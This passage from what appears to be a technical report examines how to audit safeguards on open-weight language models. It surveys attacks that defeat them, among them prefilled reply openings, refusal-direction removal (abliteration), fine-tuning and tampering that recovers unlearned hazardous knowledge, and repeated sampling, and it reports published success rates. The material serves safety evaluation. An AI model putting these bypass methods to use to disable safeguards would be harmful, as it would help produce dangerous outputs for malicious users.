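The method is more useful for deciding whether an attack has really succeeded. If an experiment reveals part of a secret key, Common Criteria requires the evaluator to consider how an attacker would get the rest. Similarly, if a fine-tuned model answers a few hazardous questions, the auditor should ask whether the attacker could go on to get substantial help with a harmful task.

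### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general Common Criteria method gives one score for the whole attack, but smartcard evaluators score two stages separately. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, calls these stages identification and exploitation. Identification covers working out the attack and demonstrating it, which may take months. Exploitation covers repeating it on another card, and the method assumes that a different attacker does this with full instructions from the first. The final score is the sum of the two. ENISA's page for *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (ENISA, 2025) lists December 2025 as the date of the final text, but the points below come from the February draft.

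| | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| Proficient attacker | 2 | 2 |
| Expert attacker | 5 | 4 |
| Standard equipment | 1 | 2 |
| Specialised equipment | 3 | 4 |

On this scale, finding the four-day attack scores 5: 2 for time, 2 for expertise and 1 for equipment. If a layman with standard equipment can then repeat the attack in a few hours, repeating it also scores 5, for a total of 10. This total can't be compared with the bands in the general method, because the two scales award points differently.

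Someone who wants an unsafeguarded model may not need to repeat the attack, since the first attacker can upload the altered model. In a closely equivalent smartcard case, where many cards share one master key and an attacker extracts it, ENISA gives no points for repetition because the instructions already contain the key. By the same reasoning, the score for the model falls from 10 to 5. The remaining 5 points measure only the first attacker's work. Everyone else needs only a download link, so an audit should report their effort separately from the first attacker's.

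ENISA assumes full sharing among attackers but notes that this is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep an attack to themselves. Sharing is common for open-weight models, as the thousands of publicly available models with disabled safeguards show.

The smartcard rules also give a rough guide for classifying equipment by purchase price. Equipment is standard up to €10,000, specialised between €10,000 and €200,000, and bespoke above that. ENISA allows evaluators to reconsider the bespoke label if an attacker can rent the equipment. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, because an attacker can rent an expensive processor for a few hours.

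### Flaws that nobody can patch

A penetration test is most valuable when the client acts on it. Scarfone and colleagues recommend a fix for every finding, then a new test to confirm that it works. Similarly, a developer that audits a model before release can strengthen the safeguard and test it again, or decide not to publish the weights. After release, the developer can use a finding only to improve the next model.

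Many software flaws are mistakes that a programmer can correct without removing anything users want, but fine-tuning attacks exploit the ability to fine-tune the model, which honest users also need.

Attack scores tend to fall over time, which makes the lack of patches worse. Common Criteria notes that freely distributed tools can let unskilled people carry out attacks that once required expertise. Similarly, under ENISA's rules, the work of inventing a new type of attack stops counting toward the score after a date set by the certification body. Card issuers can respond by replacing their cards, and ENISA gives three to five years as the normal life of a card generation. Nobody can withdraw downloaded models, so an attack that scores 11 on the day of release may score zero a year later while people are still using the same files.

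### When a short test finds nothing

If a team fails to break a safeguard in two weeks, the client learns only that this team could not break it in that time. Another team, or the same team with a third week, might have succeeded. The failed attempt also gives the safeguard no score, because scores are based on attacks that work. Even a formal pass covers only the attacker named in the evaluation. FMV's *Scheme Note 22*, guidance from the Swedish certification body, explains that an evaluation for resistance to Basic attackers doesn't consider attacks that require Moderate potential or more.

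Penetration testers often reply that white-box access makes up for limited time. A real attacker might spend months mapping a network that the client can describe in an afternoon, so a short test with full documentation can stand in for a much longer attack. The Common Criteria manual supports the general idea, since it treats the factors as partly interchangeable and lists expertise and equipment as possible substitutes for time.

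Smartcard evaluators also separate their own working time from the time they estimate an attacker would need. ENISA expects testing a new chip at the most demanding level to take about three person-months. The evaluators then estimate how long the easiest attack would take, which can be longer than they spent on it. To estimate more than four months, they must justify the extrapolation with measurements rather than intuition or a lucky success.

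For PIN guessing, the extrapolation is simple arithmetic. It is much less reliable for fine-tuning, because a change of method can make an attack faster. When Rosati and colleagues rescaled a filtered model's weights before training, the model learned more in the same number of updates. An estimate based on the ordinary attack would have overstated its resistance.

The testers' reply is also weaker for open-weight models, because the real attacker has white-box access too, and has no deadline. To give the testers an advantage, the developer has to share things it doesn't publish, such as the model from before unlearning, the documents removed from the training data, or records of attacks that nearly worked. If the testers then succeed, they have to estimate how long the attack would take without the unpublished material, because ENISA requires the score to reflect how hard the whole attack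 would be for someone outside the evaluators' laboratory.

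## Access level, and what changes when the attacker can fine-tune

The penetration-testing labels black-box, grey-box and white-box suit language models poorly, partly because people disagree about where fine-tuning belongs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access and fine-tuning with a custom training objective as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, along with source code and training data.

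Both schemes describe outside evaluators working with a company's permission, and neither has a level for someone who has downloaded the files. An audit of an open-weight model should therefore list what the attacker can do.

### Five levels of access

| What the attacker can use | Safeguards still in place | Limits on the attacker | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts through a service | Everything in the weights, plus filters and monitoring | Rate limits, price, account bans | The provider |
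| Sampling settings and the start of the reply | The same, but refusal training is easier to get around | The same | The provider, which can also remove the option |
| A provider's fine-tuning service | Filters and monitoring; safeguards in the weights may not survive | The same, plus checks on the training data and the tuned model | The provider |
| Reading and changing activations | Filters and monitoring, if the model runs on the provider's servers | Contracts, logs and rate limits | The provider, until the attacker has the weights |
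| Full control of the weights | Only what survives tampering | The attacker's own compute, data, skill and time | Nobody |

Someone who downloads a model has all five kinds of access. When a provider hosts the model, the middle levels don't form a strict order, because a customer may be able to fine-tune the model but not read its activations, and an evaluator may be able to read activations but not train the model.

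### Control of the reply

A language model writes one token at a time. If x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the model picks each new token from the distribution

P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

Refusal training often works by making a refusal the most likely start to the reply. An attacker who can write the first few tokens of the reply can begin a compliant answer instead, and the model continues from there.

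*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested prefill attacks on 50 open-weight models. It used 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 23 kinds of prefilled opening with five versions of each. An attack succeeded only if two separate classifiers judged the answer harmful enough. When the attacker could try all 115 openings, success approached 100% for nearly every large recent model. The most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, still gave harmful answers to 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

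Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without writing the opening of the model's answer, which shows how much the extra access contributed. DeepSeek-R1 still gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests, so an attacker could usually succeed just by repeating the request. Other models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, refused far more consistently until the attacker could write the opening.

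A company that runs its own model can stop users from writing the start of the model's replies. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once invited developers to do this. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from a maker of AI agent software, Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support it. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores customers' sampling settings, which control how often a model picks less likely words. Nobody can remove either option from a downloaded model, because the user's own software chooses the tokens.

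### Fine-tuning through a provider

In a fine-tuning service, the provider trains a private copy of the model on examples a customer uploads and keeps that copy on its own servers. The provider decides which training methods and settings to offer. It can also reject the data, test the tuned model before deploying it, filter its answers and close the customer's account.

An attacker using such a service has to change the model without getting caught, so the budget needs a limit on visibly harmful data. An auditor could set this limit as the number of uploaded examples that the provider's own checks would flag. Even the best detector in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) caught only 56.2% of adversarial jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

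An attacker who has the weights can train on openly harmful text, choose any training method and start again after a failure, with no rate limits or outside filters. Struppek and colleagues' full set of openings amounts to 20,585 attempts per model. A provider could notice that many attempts on a model it hosts, but an attacker who has downloaded the model can run them unobserved.

Suppose a safeguard survives fine-tuning on 5,000 examples that pass a provider's checks but fails after 100 openly harmful ones. A provider with reliable checks might reasonably offer fine-tuning on that model. A developer planning to publish the weights should treat the safeguard as one that fails after 100 examples, because anyone who downloads the weights can train on any data. An auditor who tests only with data that passes the checks therefore underestimates what a downloader can do, while one who allows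 any data overestimates what a customer of the fine-tuning service can do.

Providers can also withdraw fine-tuning altogether. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Anyone who has downloaded gpt-oss-120b can keep fine-tuning it after that date.

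### Access to activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. Unlike weights, they change with every input. Companies rarely let the public see them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could work with activations through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. They warn that this access can help someone reconstruct parts of the model, so the company would still need contracts, access controls and logs.

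An attacker who can change a model's activations may be able to disable refusals without any training. In many chat models, refusals depend largely on a signal along a single direction in the activations, which refusal-direction removal (also called abliteration) deletes. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can edit them to make the deletion permanent and share the altered model as an ordinary set of files.

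### Two attacks that need no training

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. SEAM links harmful and harmless training, so that fine-tuning the model for harm also damages its general ability. Earlier work had not tested either safeguard against refusal-direction removal or a pre-written opening.

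Kuo and colleagues applied each safeguard to Llama 3.1 8B and attacked the resulting models with prompts from BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench. Another language model judged the answers. They used one generic phrase as the pre-written opening throughout. They tried 96 configurations of refusal-direction removal, varying where they edited the network and how strongly, and counted a prompt as broken if any configuration produced a harmful answer.

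With no attack, the SEAM model gave harmful answers to 2% of BeaverTails prompts, 0% of AdvBench prompts and 1% of HarmBench prompts. The opening alone raised these figures to between 6% and 10%. Removing the refusal direction alone raised them to 73%, 96% and 93%. Combining the two attacks worked no better than removing the refusal direction alone on BeaverTails, and slightly worse on the other two.

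Taking the best of 96 configurations gives the attacker many chances at each prompt, so Kuo and colleagues also measured smaller searches. They picked configurations at random or by how well they worked on a separate set of prompts. The table shows the SEAM model's attack success rates.

| Configurations tried | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, pre-selected | AdvBench, random | AdvBench, pre-selected | HarmBench, random | HarmBench, pre-selected |
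|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 58% | 4% | 84% | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 16% | 69% | 16% | 95% | 22% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 70% | 28% | 96% | 36% | 93% |
| 20 | 39% | 72% | 49% | 96% | 56% | 93% |
| 96 | 73% | 73% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 93% |

An auditor who tried one random configuration would have concluded that SEAM worked, but five well-chosen configurations were enough to break most prompts in every collection. The attack also left the model useful. After one pre-selected edit, its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

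TAR held up better. On BeaverTails, removing the refusal direction raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 26%. The size of TAR's advantage elsewhere is unclear because the paper's tables report different results for the full search. The main comparison gives 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while the breakdown by number of configurations gives 68% and 77%. The TAR model also scored only 47.4% on MMLU before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the original Llama, so part of its resistance may come from being a worse model.

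### Why weaker attacks still belong in the audit

More access can't make an ideal attacker less successful. Let 𝒜₁ be the set of attacks that need only prompts and 𝒜₅ the set available with full control of the weights. A downloader can also send prompts, so 𝒜₅ contains 𝒜₁, and

max success over 𝒜₅ ≥ max success over 𝒜₁.

An auditor with the weights still needs to run simpler attacks alongside fine-tuning, because a particular fine-tuning run can easily do worse than a simpler method. The inequality concerns the best possible attack, and auditors run only a few.

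Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and it then answered 76.6% of harmful prompts. When they removed its refusal direction instead, it answered 99.0%. With TAR, the figures were 50.4% after fine-tuning and 83.0% after refusal-direction removal. The fine-tuning attack was mild, and a stronger one might have closed the gap, but an auditor who had run only that attack would have overrated TAR considerably.

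The ranking of simple attacks also changes from model to model. On a small Qwen model protected by SEAM, the pre-written opening raised attack success from 1% to 34%, while removing the refusal direction reached only 16%. Combining the two attacks reached 63%.

Success rates can also hide differences in how useful the answers are. Struppek and colleagues used a language model as a judge to compare answers obtained with a pre-written opening against answers from versions of the same models with refusals removed. For gpt-oss-120b, the judge preferred the answers obtained with the opening 86.9% of the time. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, it preferred the answers from the version with refusals removed 92.2% of the time. An audit that ran only one of these attacks would have underestimated how much help one of the two models could give.

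A defence may also weaken one attack without affecting another. Kuo and colleagues trained a model to keep refusing after refusal-direction removal, which cut that attack's success rate from 99% to 65%, but the success rate of fine-tuning attacks stayed at about 77%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning were brittle against attacks that needed fewer resources, and recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

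An attacker with full control of the weights can also delete some of them, merge the model with another, or store the weights at lower precision. Casper and colleagues list all three among the changes that can weaken safeguards. People often lower the precision just to fit a model on a smaller computer.

### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

Nobody can test every prompt, so the worst answer a tester finds shows only that the model can behave at least that badly. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether tampering with a model could help estimate what untried prompts might do. They compared this to designing a building for loads well above those it should ever carry.

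They trained Llama 3 8B with eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They saved eight versions from each method and added a published TAR model. They then attacked all 65 models with five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering, and measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test where random guessing gets about 25%. The table shows the best version for four of the methods.

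| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Results for representation rerouting depend heavily on the attacker's access. The unlearned model did little better than guessing when attackers could only prompt it, but when they could tamper with it, it recovered most of the capability that unlearning had appeared to remove.

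The recovery took very little training, and the tampering attacks needed less computation than the prompt attacks. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. TAR was the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its accuracy by more than 10 points, but Che and colleagues' TAR models often had trouble producing fluent text.

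The better of low-rank and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. For a tougher test, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute used a private attack that most of their co-authors couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. So fine-tuning usually gave a conservative estimate of how well prompt attacks would work, but the exceptions mean it isn't a guaranteed upper bound.

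Other kinds of tampering better predicted how models would rank. Deleting some weights, disturbing the activations or fine-tuning on harmless text tended to work best on models that were weak against prompts. This relationship was weaker for the private attack and held only for weight deletion and harmless fine-tuning. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that already used prompt results raised the correlation between its predictions and the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83.

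All 65 models came from the same original model, and most were snapshots from the same few training runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. Che and colleagues ran a parallel test of refusal training on only nine models. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but the test gave no clear evidence that tampering results predicted the success of prompt attacks.

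### Is fine-tuning the right worst case?

There is a strong case for testing fine-tuning on a model that anyone can download, because attackers already use it and it can change a model more than a prompt or a single edit can.

The main objection is that fine-tuning can add knowledge as well as reveal it, so auditors may blame the safeguard for knowledge the attacker supplied. This applies to Che and colleagues' main fine-tuning attacks, which trained on biology papers. Still, added knowledge seems unlikely to explain most of the recovery. A few dozen passages are little material for a broad test, and none of the attacked models in the table scored above 71%, the score the original model reached after tampering. The speed of recovery is weaker evidence, because Rosati and colleagues give an example of fast learning without hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger's tests on separate facts are more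 convincing.

The objection is important when an audit tests whether an unlearning method removed knowledge. It matters less when the audit is meant to inform a decision about publishing the weights, because the attacker's final model is dangerous however it got its knowledge.

The objection is stronger for a model that stays on a provider's servers with no fine-tuning option, because a fine-tuning result may greatly exaggerate what customers can do. It is better to treat such a result as a reason to look harder for prompts, and as an estimate of what would happen if someone stole the weights.

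Kuo and colleagues argue that safeguards such as TAR and SEAM are built on the assumption that an attacker must use fine-tuning to introduce harmful behaviour, when the original model already contains much of the knowledge. In their view, treating fine-tuning as the worst case has led designers to neglect attackers who only want to switch off refusals. Their results support this, particularly for SEAM. Any audit of an open-weight release should include fine-tuning, but it shouldn't be the only attack tested.

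### Safeguards lost by accident

Some people remove a safeguard by accident. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, put it on its website and never learn that it has become more willing to answer dangerous questions. Casper and colleagues list harmless fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour, even in models that are relatively safe when released.

This also makes malicious jobs harder to detect. Egler and colleagues tested their detector on five harmless fine-tuning jobs as well as the adversarial ones. They attribute some of its false alarms to real weaknesses that harmless training accidentally introduced. A provider could reasonably want to catch those cases too, but the customer has done nothing wrong.

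An audit should test accidental safeguard loss separately because the user isn't trying to cause harm. The user trains once on ordinary data with standard settings. A malicious attacker keeps the most harmful of many runs, so the auditor reports the worst result. For accidental loss, the average result across a range of ordinary fine-tuning jobs is more informative, as is how often the safeguard fails badly. The test prompts should also be ones that the firm's customers might plausibly send.

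A provider that hosts the model can test each fine-tuned copy and keep its filters in place. A firm that downloads the model has to do both itself, so the developer should publish the test and explain that users need to repeat it after any fine-tuning. Refusal training is probably the safeguard most at risk, since fine-tuning on harmless text can make a model refuse less often but can't easily supply hazardous knowledge the model never had.

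### Staged release

Casper and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step while watching for misuse and improving the safeguards. The release might begin with a small group of testers, continue with a public service and a fine-tuning service, and end with downloadable weights.

Each stage needs its own threat model. During the first stages, the provider can enforce query limits and switch the model off. Once the weights are released, it can no longer do either to any attacker, even though the model hasn't changed. An attack that succeeded at an earlier stage will usually still work after release, as long as it depended on the model itself. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because a filter or rate limit that no longer applies may have been all that stopped it.

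The fine-tuning stage is the one most like release. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer would usually leave the training data unrestricted at this stage, to see what people would do with the weights. Malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their data. But if the developer has announced a release date, a serious attacker can wait for it, so a trial that finds no misuse is poor evidence that nobody plans to misuse the model.

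Developers can also use technical measures that stop short of full release, and each implies a different attacker. A developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own servers and let users run the rest. Auditors then have to ask what resources an attacker would need to reconstruct the missing layers, which researchers don't yet understand well for large models. Encrypting the model so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it would be more restrictive, but Casper and colleagues report that current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and Llama 3 8B has hundreds of times as many.

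Few developers have reported a full-access audit before publishing the weights. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention tampering.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in that time. An audit report should therefore include a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights, so that anyone can check whether they match the published ones.

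## How many queries to allow the attacker

The outputs of language models and image generators are usually partly random, so the same prompt can fail fifty times and then succeed. The result of an audit therefore depends on how many queries the testers make.

### What limits the number of attempts

A provider that runs the model can limit queries through rate limits, prices and account bans. Suppose a service allows 50 messages an hour and bans an account after 20 flagged requests. The hourly cap would allow 1,200 attempts a day, but an attacker gets only 20 per account if every request is flagged. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating how many queries an adversary can make and checking that an attack would need more. It notes that a provider could enforce the limit by restricting the rate of requests.

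Nobody can enforce a query limit on a downloaded model, but each attempt still takes computing power. A 500-token answer from a model with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 7 trillion operations, using the usual estimate of two operations per parameter for each generated token. The 17-hour fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used enough computation to generate about 1.8 million such answers. The real number would be lower, because generating text usually uses a processor less efficiently than training does. Even so, an audit that allows that attack but only 100 attempts per request sets an inconsistent budget.

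The attacker also has to check the answers, which can take almost no effort or far more than generating them, depending on the task.

### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a safeguard fails once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.001), an attacker's chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. The safeguard will look excellent to an auditor who tries each request once, but it will probably fail against someone who tries a thousand times.

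To find how many attempts give a chance P of success, rearrange the formula:

N ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p).

In an example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B, an older open-weight model, is given the first 50 tokens of a training passage and has a 16.2% chance of reproducing the next 50 exactly under ordinary random sampling. An attacker would need about six attempts on average, or 17 for a 95% chance of success. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, it never reproduces the passage, because at one point the correct token is only the second most likely. Repeating a greedy test gives essentially the same answer each time, so allowing many attempts per prompt is useful only with random sampling.

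An auditor who has the weights and knows the exact target text can also calculate p without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token. This takes one pass through the model and works even when p is too small to estimate by sampling. It doesn't work for most harmful requests, because a harmful answer can take too many forms to list.

### When every attempt fails

An auditor who sees no successes in N attempts can only put an upper bound on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The 95% upper bound is the p at which all N attempts would fail 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.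 After 1,000 attempts with no successes, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.3%.

A test in which all N attempts fail provides little reassurance about an attacker who can also make N attempts. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker's overall chance is below 10%, the auditor needs to make about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker will, all without success. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that is roughly 28,000 attempts for each request.

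When some attempts succeed, a standard binomial confidence bound replaces the rule of three. For example, two successes in 1,000 attempts give an upper bound of about 0.63%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) applied this bound to a version of Llama 2 trained to unlearn Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the knowledge was gone. With random sampling, the upper bound on the chance of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. An upper bound can be well above the true rate, but sampling also produced correct answers that the greedy test had missed.

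These bounds hold only if the attacker draws prompts from the same distribution as the auditor. Scholten and colleagues kept their prompts fixed and acknowledge that they can't assess every possible input. An attacker who changes the prompt after each failure is searching for one with a higher p, and clean results on other prompts don't limit how high that p could be. For example, an auditor who applied the rule of three to plain requests on the small Qwen model protected by SEAM could not have predicted how much a pre-written opening would help the attacker, no matter how many requests they had tried.

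### A query experiment on image generators

Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured the effect of giving an attacker more queries. They took three versions of the image generator SD-Turbo, each with sexual content erased by a different method. ESD fine-tunes the model, UCE edits its weights with a formula, and TraSCE needs no training. They then ran three published methods of searching for adversarial prompts with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, using five random seeds for each budget.

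| Erasure method | Success rate at 100 queries | Success rate at 10,000 queries | Highest seed at 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

An auditor who stopped at 100 queries would have given all three methods a perfect score. Attack success rates rose with each increase in budget and showed no sign of levelling off by 10,000 queries, so the experiment doesn't show where they would.

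The spread between seeds also widened as the budget grew. Part of this is unavoidable, because rates close to zero have little room to differ. But an auditor who ran a single seed at 10,000 queries could have gotten a result far from the average. Mansi and colleagues conclude that auditors can't use a success rate to infer leakage beyond the budget tested, and they propose a statistical certificate instead.

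Under the repeated-tries formula, a small constant chance of success per query is enough to produce such a rise, even if the attacks do not improve with more queries. If every query had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, the success rate would be about 1% at 100 queries, 10% at 1,000 and 63% at 10,000, which is close to the UCE result at both ends. The same mitigation could therefore score almost perfectly at 100 queries and fail at 10,000.

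### Some requests are easier to break than others

A single value of p rarely describes a whole set of harmful requests. Suppose that 10 requests out of 100 each have a 10% chance of success per attempt, and the other 90 never succeed. The average p is 1%, so the formula predicts that 63% of requests will succeed within 100 attempts. The true figure is 10%, because extra attempts don't help with the other 90.

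Estimating p separately for each request introduces the opposite error. A request with a true p of 0.2% will usually produce no successes in 100 attempts, so the auditor records its p as zero and predicts that it will never succeed, even though it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this error by using the first 100 attempts to predict success at 1,000. The study ran three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, using 159 harmful requests and two automatic graders. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula gave predictions that were off by 12 percentage points on average. They were too low in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. In the twelfth, predicted and measured success were both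 100%.

Their alternative assumes that p varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n attempts, the prediction for a larger budget N is

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α,

where the auditor estimates α from the number of successes on each request. Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The formula then predicts about 80% at 1,000. In the experiment, this method cut the average error to 1.7 points. Feng and colleagues tested it up to 1,000 attempts, so a prediction for a million would be much less certain. It also assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method.

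The ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly alters letters in the request did worse on the first attempt than a method that uses a specially trained model to write additions to the request. The random method overtook the other at 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the random method had succeeded on 93% of requests and the other on 75%. An auditor who used single-attempt results to choose the strongest attack would therefore have chosen the wrong one for a budget of 1,000 attempts.

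The same variation matters when an attacker, or a group of ordinary users, sends many different prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) finds that much of the risk comes from the few prompts most likely to produce a bad output. A sample of 100 prompts will typically include one from the worst 1%, and a sample of 10,000 will typically include one from the worst 0.01%. The highest chance of a bad output from any single prompt therefore tends to rise as more prompts are sent.

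### Repeated sampling from unlearned models

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more an unlearned model reveals when an attacker samples many answers to each question. Its metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. If the grader gives only yes-or-no scores, this is the chance that at least one of the k answers leaks.

Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so they drew 200 for each question. If c of n answers leak, the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one leak is

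1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If two of 200 answers leak, for example, a random group of 64 contains at least one of them 54% of the time.

The table shows results on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, for a model with about a billion parameters. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The retrained model's training data excluded the material that the other models were supposed to forget.

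| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 72% | 89% |
| Retrained without the material | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| GradDiff | 26% | 65% | 84% |
| NPO | 21% | 56% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 37% | 55% |
| LoUK | 5% | 29% | 60% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

Measured leakage rises steeply for every method except RULE, but it also rises steeply for the retrained model, which had nothing to leak. Many of the answers can be guessed, such as which field an author writes about, and the grader may also have accepted some wrong answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods provide only limited forgetting. Comparison with the retrained model supports this for GradDiff, which leaked 21 points more at 128 samples, and less strongly for NPO, which leaked 12 points more. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model at every sample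 size.

LoUK looks better than BLUR-NPO with one sample but worse with 128, so here too the ranking depends on N. RULE, developed by Reisizadeh and colleagues, repeatedly samples the model's answers during training and adds those that leak to the material the model must forget. It therefore trains against much the same attack as the test, so its low score may not carry over to other attacks.

Sampling settings mattered as much as the number of samples. Top-p, a common setting, restricts the model to the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. On TOFU, leakage rose sharply with more samples when top-p was 1.0, which removes the restriction, but barely rose when top-p was 0.2, even when other settings made the output more random. Because a downloader controls these settings, the auditor should test several and report the one that produces the most leakage.

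A flat curve can also mean that the model is broken. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, a model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% accuracy, about chance, no matter how many answers the testers sampled. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when they gave it no options, it wrote gibberish.

### Knowledge that sampling can't reach

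A model can memorise text that no attacker could obtain by sampling. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B for memorisation of *The Da Vinci Code*. For passages throughout the book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated its probability of producing the next 50 exactly. For comparison, they used a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the newer book, after removing quotations from older works.

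By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book. For an attacker who wants a 95% chance of obtaining each passage, 100,000 samples per passage would be enough for only 12.3% of the book. Reaching the full 68.5% would take about 3 × 10^21 samples, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand samples a second.

The 12.3% is the more useful figure for a model behind a service, but it is less reassuring for an open-weight release, where the attacker can fine-tune the model to make the remaining passages more likely. Other ways of generating text can also be far more efficient than plain sampling. Cooper and colleagues cite one that recovers low-probability passages with about as much effort as drawing 20 samples. An auditor should therefore treat a very large N as the effort required by one method, since other attacks may require much less.

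### Who recognises a success

Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example from a news dataset, a question about the new number of a bus route to Hel, Poland, that used to be 666. With greedy decoding, a model unlearned with NPO produced irrelevant text, but one of 64 random samples contained the right answer, 669. So did one of 64 samples from the retrained model, which had been trained without the article. The grader could identify the correct answer because it had the answer to compare against, but someone trying to find out the route number would have had no reason to prefer 669 to the other guesses.

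*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) addresses this problem with a formal game. The attacker knows the opening of a training document and wants the secret text that follows. It can send the model any number of prompts and see the next-token probabilities. It then submits a list of at most m candidates and wins if the secret is among them. Because only the list is limited, m can represent the number of candidates the attacker is able to check.

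They compare the attacker with someone who makes m guesses without using the model. The guesser's chance of success, κ(m), satisfies

κ(m) ≤ m × 2^(−H),

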